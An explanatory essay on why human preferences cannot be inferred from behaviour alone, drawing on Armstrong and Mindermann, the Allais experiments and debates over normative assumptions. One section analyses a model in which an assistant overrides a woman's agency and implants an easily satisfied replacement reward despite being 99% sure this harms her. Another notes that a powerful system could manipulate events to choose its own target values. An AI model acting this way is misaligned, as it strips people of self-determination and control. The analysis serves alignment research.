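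This view fits how researchers usually work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people are still learning. We can test part of this assumption by checking whether a film viewer's choices settle down over time. But no record of her choices can test the further assumption that she settles on what she wants rather than on a habit.

Under Sotala's proposal, too, even with a complete measurement of the woman's value function, someone would have to decide whether an assistant should follow its noon rating of the exercise class or its evening one. Everyone who applies the same rule for identifying the reward in a program's code gets the same answer, but someone still has to decide that the component identified is what the agent wants.

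Physicists define temperature in a way that helps them predict and explain things, and nobody accuses them of making a value judgement. A definition of preference could succeed in the same way. But all compatible pairs predict behaviour equally well, so the definition would have to help explain the brain, and the best explanation might include nothing that we would want an assistant to serve. More precise descriptions of how a person decides do narrow the range of sensible assumptions. For example, psychology can rule out an account on which she enjoys random numbers if nothing in her brain responds to them with pleasure, and if we agree that a preference requires such a response.

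### What moral realists can accept

Moral realists think that some things are good or right regardless of what anyone believes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says they see ethical philosophy as an inquiry into an objective reality, much like science. Some anti-realists also want to speak of normative truth, but they think the inquiry itself helps determine what is true.

A reader of Armstrong's post on regret thought that it assumed anti-realism without defending it, and that a realist could give the same account. The reader was right about the theorem, since its proof depends on whether behaviour reveals a true reward, not on whether one exists. A realist can say that one normative assumption is correct, that we might be wrong about which, and that finding it takes ethical argument as well as observation. On this view, the choice is a value judgement that can be true or false.

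Realists have to reject Armstrong's claim that the assumption defines the reward. He replies that they should still concentrate on the procedure. Even if a true reward exists, nobody has defined it satisfactorily, and it is hard to make a method converge on something undefined. This is good advice for people designing a method, but it doesn't show that the realists are wrong, since people studied heat long before they could define temperature.

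Realism about what is good also doesn't settle what a particular person wants. It may be objectively good for the woman to exercise, but she may still prefer television. A realist who infers what she wants from what is good for her has added the assumption that people want what is good for them.

### How far people agree

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong says, for example, that he has yet to hear anyone argue that people really value owning things at prices close to random numbers. If nearly everyone makes the same assumptions, calling them value judgements may seem misleading, because it suggests they are a matter of taste.

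Armstrong and Mindermann draw a different conclusion from this agreement. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from watching each other. Agreement makes those assumptions easier to find and less controversial to use, but it doesn't turn them into observations. The claim that unnecessary pain is bad, for example, is a value judgement even though everyone agrees with it.

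The agreement also has limits. In 1984, Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences. She attributed these to different cultural ideas of what a person is, not to differences in experience or information. If she is right, giving both groups the same facts wouldn't remove the differences. Her findings are indirect evidence, since two people can explain an action differently and still agree that it was irrational. Lillard's *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior* reviews further ethnographic and experimental reports of cultural variation in how people understand minds and behaviour.

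A 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky bears more directly on rationality. They used Allais's problem, in which many people choose the certain $500,000 in the first pair of options but the riskier gamble in the second. If each option is described as a lottery with 100 tickets, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 under either option in the first pair and nothing under either option in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that these tickets therefore shouldn't affect the choice. Allais thought it reasonable that they do, since they make $500,000 certain in the first pair.

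Slovic and Tversky gave each person an argument for the position opposing their choices, then asked them to choose again. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after reading the argument. Savage had also changed his mind. When Allais first showed him such a problem, he made the choices Allais predicted, but he later called them an error.

Slovic and Tversky had only 29 subjects, who made hypothetical choices. A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. After reading an argument for Allais's position, 33 of the 87 people who had followed Savage's principle abandoned it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 who had violated the principle switched to following it. The share who violated it therefore stayed at about 41%. But when Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people in 2022 whether they wanted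 the principle to apply to their choices, 83% said yes. Three-quarters of these people then violated it, and when they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. People seem to find Savage's principle more attractive in the abstract than in Allais's problem, so an observer can't tell for certain from either finding which choice was the mistake.

Disagreement may be more common outside the laboratory. *Ethics is not geometry* points out that psychologists deliberately study biases that have nothing to do with values. Someone who looked through all of human behaviour would find many habits of thought that could be either biases or preferences. The post's example is that people who become paralysed are extremely depressed, and lottery winners very happy, for only a limited time. We might call this a failure to appreciate one's circumstances, but the post argues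 that the habit helps people get what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes reflects the person who made it, including her culture and even how the question was put to her. This is well supported for cases like Allais's problem, but for random numbers and mug prices there is stronger evidence that people agree on the division.

### When an assistant can change what people want

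So far the assistant has taken the woman's reward as given and tried to serve it, but it might also be able to change her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertisements that manipulate people into buying a product, after which the advertiser's software infers that they like it. Propaganda, drugs and brain surgery could change people much more.

They model this in an appendix. The assistant can leave a person alone, or override her so that she behaves as if she wanted some replacement reward. Her policy specifies what she would do in each case. For the case where she acts rationally when left alone, they consider three pairs compatible with her policy.

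| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rational in both cases | Original if left alone, replacement if overridden | The assistant has given her new wishes, which she pursues well |
| Rational only if left alone | Original in both cases | The assistant makes her act against her wishes |
| Rational only if left alone | Original if left alone, replacement if overridden | The assistant controls her, but by coincidence she does what she wants |

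All three pairs make the same predictions, so we can't learn by watching her after the override whether it wronged her. Most people would choose the middle row. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an assistant that chooses that row may override her.

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.99 to the original reward and 0.01 to the version that includes the replacement. If it leaves her alone, she gets 10 under either version, since they differ only after an override. If it overrides her, she gets 100 by the replacement reward but only 9.5 by the original. The expected value of overriding her is then

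0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 1 + 9.405 = 10.405.

This is more than 10, so the assistant overrides her even though it is 99% sure that doing so makes her worse off. It would leave her alone only if the probability of the replacement were below about 0.0055.

The assistant also chooses the replacement. It can look for a reward that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the original, such as a delight in humming. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an enormous reward outweighs the sacrifices of believing.

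The result depends on comparing 100 units of one reward with 10 of another. When she has only one possible reward, we can double all its numbers without changing any decision. Here the scale matters, and her behaviour doesn't fix it, because she never gets to choose between being overridden and being left alone. If we decide that no life can be worth more than 10, the replacement is also worth at most 10, and overriding her is worth at most

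0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 9.505.

The assistant now leaves her alone. Choosing the scale is therefore another normative assumption, and it can matter more than a probability of 99%.

Limiting the scale doesn't protect someone who makes mistakes. Suppose she gets only 8 out of a possible 10 because she plans badly. An assistant that is completely sure of her reward can gain 2 by overriding her so that she pursues it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational human. They also note that their model cannot yet represent mental integrity or self-determination. We could add a reward for making her own decisions, but its size would again have to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

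### How to judge an assumption, and who should do it

If we can't choose a normative assumption by observation, we need another way to judge it. One is to ask whether the person herself would endorse it. This respects her more than the alternatives do, and it would exclude the anti-rational account of almost anyone. But her answer may depend on when we ask and which argument she read last. For example, Armstrong asks whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. He answers, "do you want it to?", and notes that people will probably decide this when sober. A commenter recalled a legend about people who carried out a major decision only if they agreed on it both drunk and sober. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule for conflicting choices, this favours neither state, but it leaves many questions undecided.

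We could instead look for agreement among everyone affected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people with a stake in each system should negotiate those standards. They think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences aren't basic facts for a machine to find. People might agree that an assistant should remind the woman about her class but never drag her there, without first agreeing on what she wants. This avoids some of the problem, but it also means that other people's views help decide how an assistant treats her, and the result depends on who takes part in the negotiation.

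Stability is a more technical requirement. An assumption that gives a different reward whenever we reorder two questions is a poor guide, and dangerous if the assistant can choose the order. Armstrong warns that if our future values depend on chance events, a powerful enough system can manipulate those events and so choose the values it is supposed to serve. But stability alone is too easy to achieve, since the assumption that everyone is indifferent to everything gives the same answer in every circumstance. Consistency is also too easy to achieve. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes extracting one consistent reward function from a person's contradictory values, but many consistent functions could result, including some that the person would hate.

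A cautious designer might prefer the assumption that does least harm if it is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann say that staying close to agnostic is desirable in some settings, because a wrong model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. In the exercise class example, suppose the assistant takes the woman to the class she booked on some evenings and leaves her alone on the rest. If we consider only the present-biased and rational accounts, it should take her on half the evenings, which limits its average regret to 1 on either account. If we add the anti-rational account, it should take her on three evenings out of four, and its average regret could be as high as 1.5. To use this criterion, we have to decide which accounts to take seriously and how to compare a loss on one with a loss on another.

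One of Armstrong's readers suggested avoiding these choices by not forcing human values into a consistent form. An AI could instead take people's incoherence into account and present the world to them in ways they would approve of. Armstrong replied that deciding how to do this amounts to choosing among human values, and that we would have to specify any vagueness we wanted to preserve. In a later comment, Armstrong describes the aim as having an AI construct values that are reasonable extensions of human ones, which leaves open who decides what is reasonable.

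The people in a position to choose the assumption don't all want the same thing. A gym that makes money from unused memberships would benefit if assistants adopted the rational account and let members stay home. A health insurer might favour the present-biased account. The woman herself might also favour it at noon, but by evening she would probably prefer the rational one.
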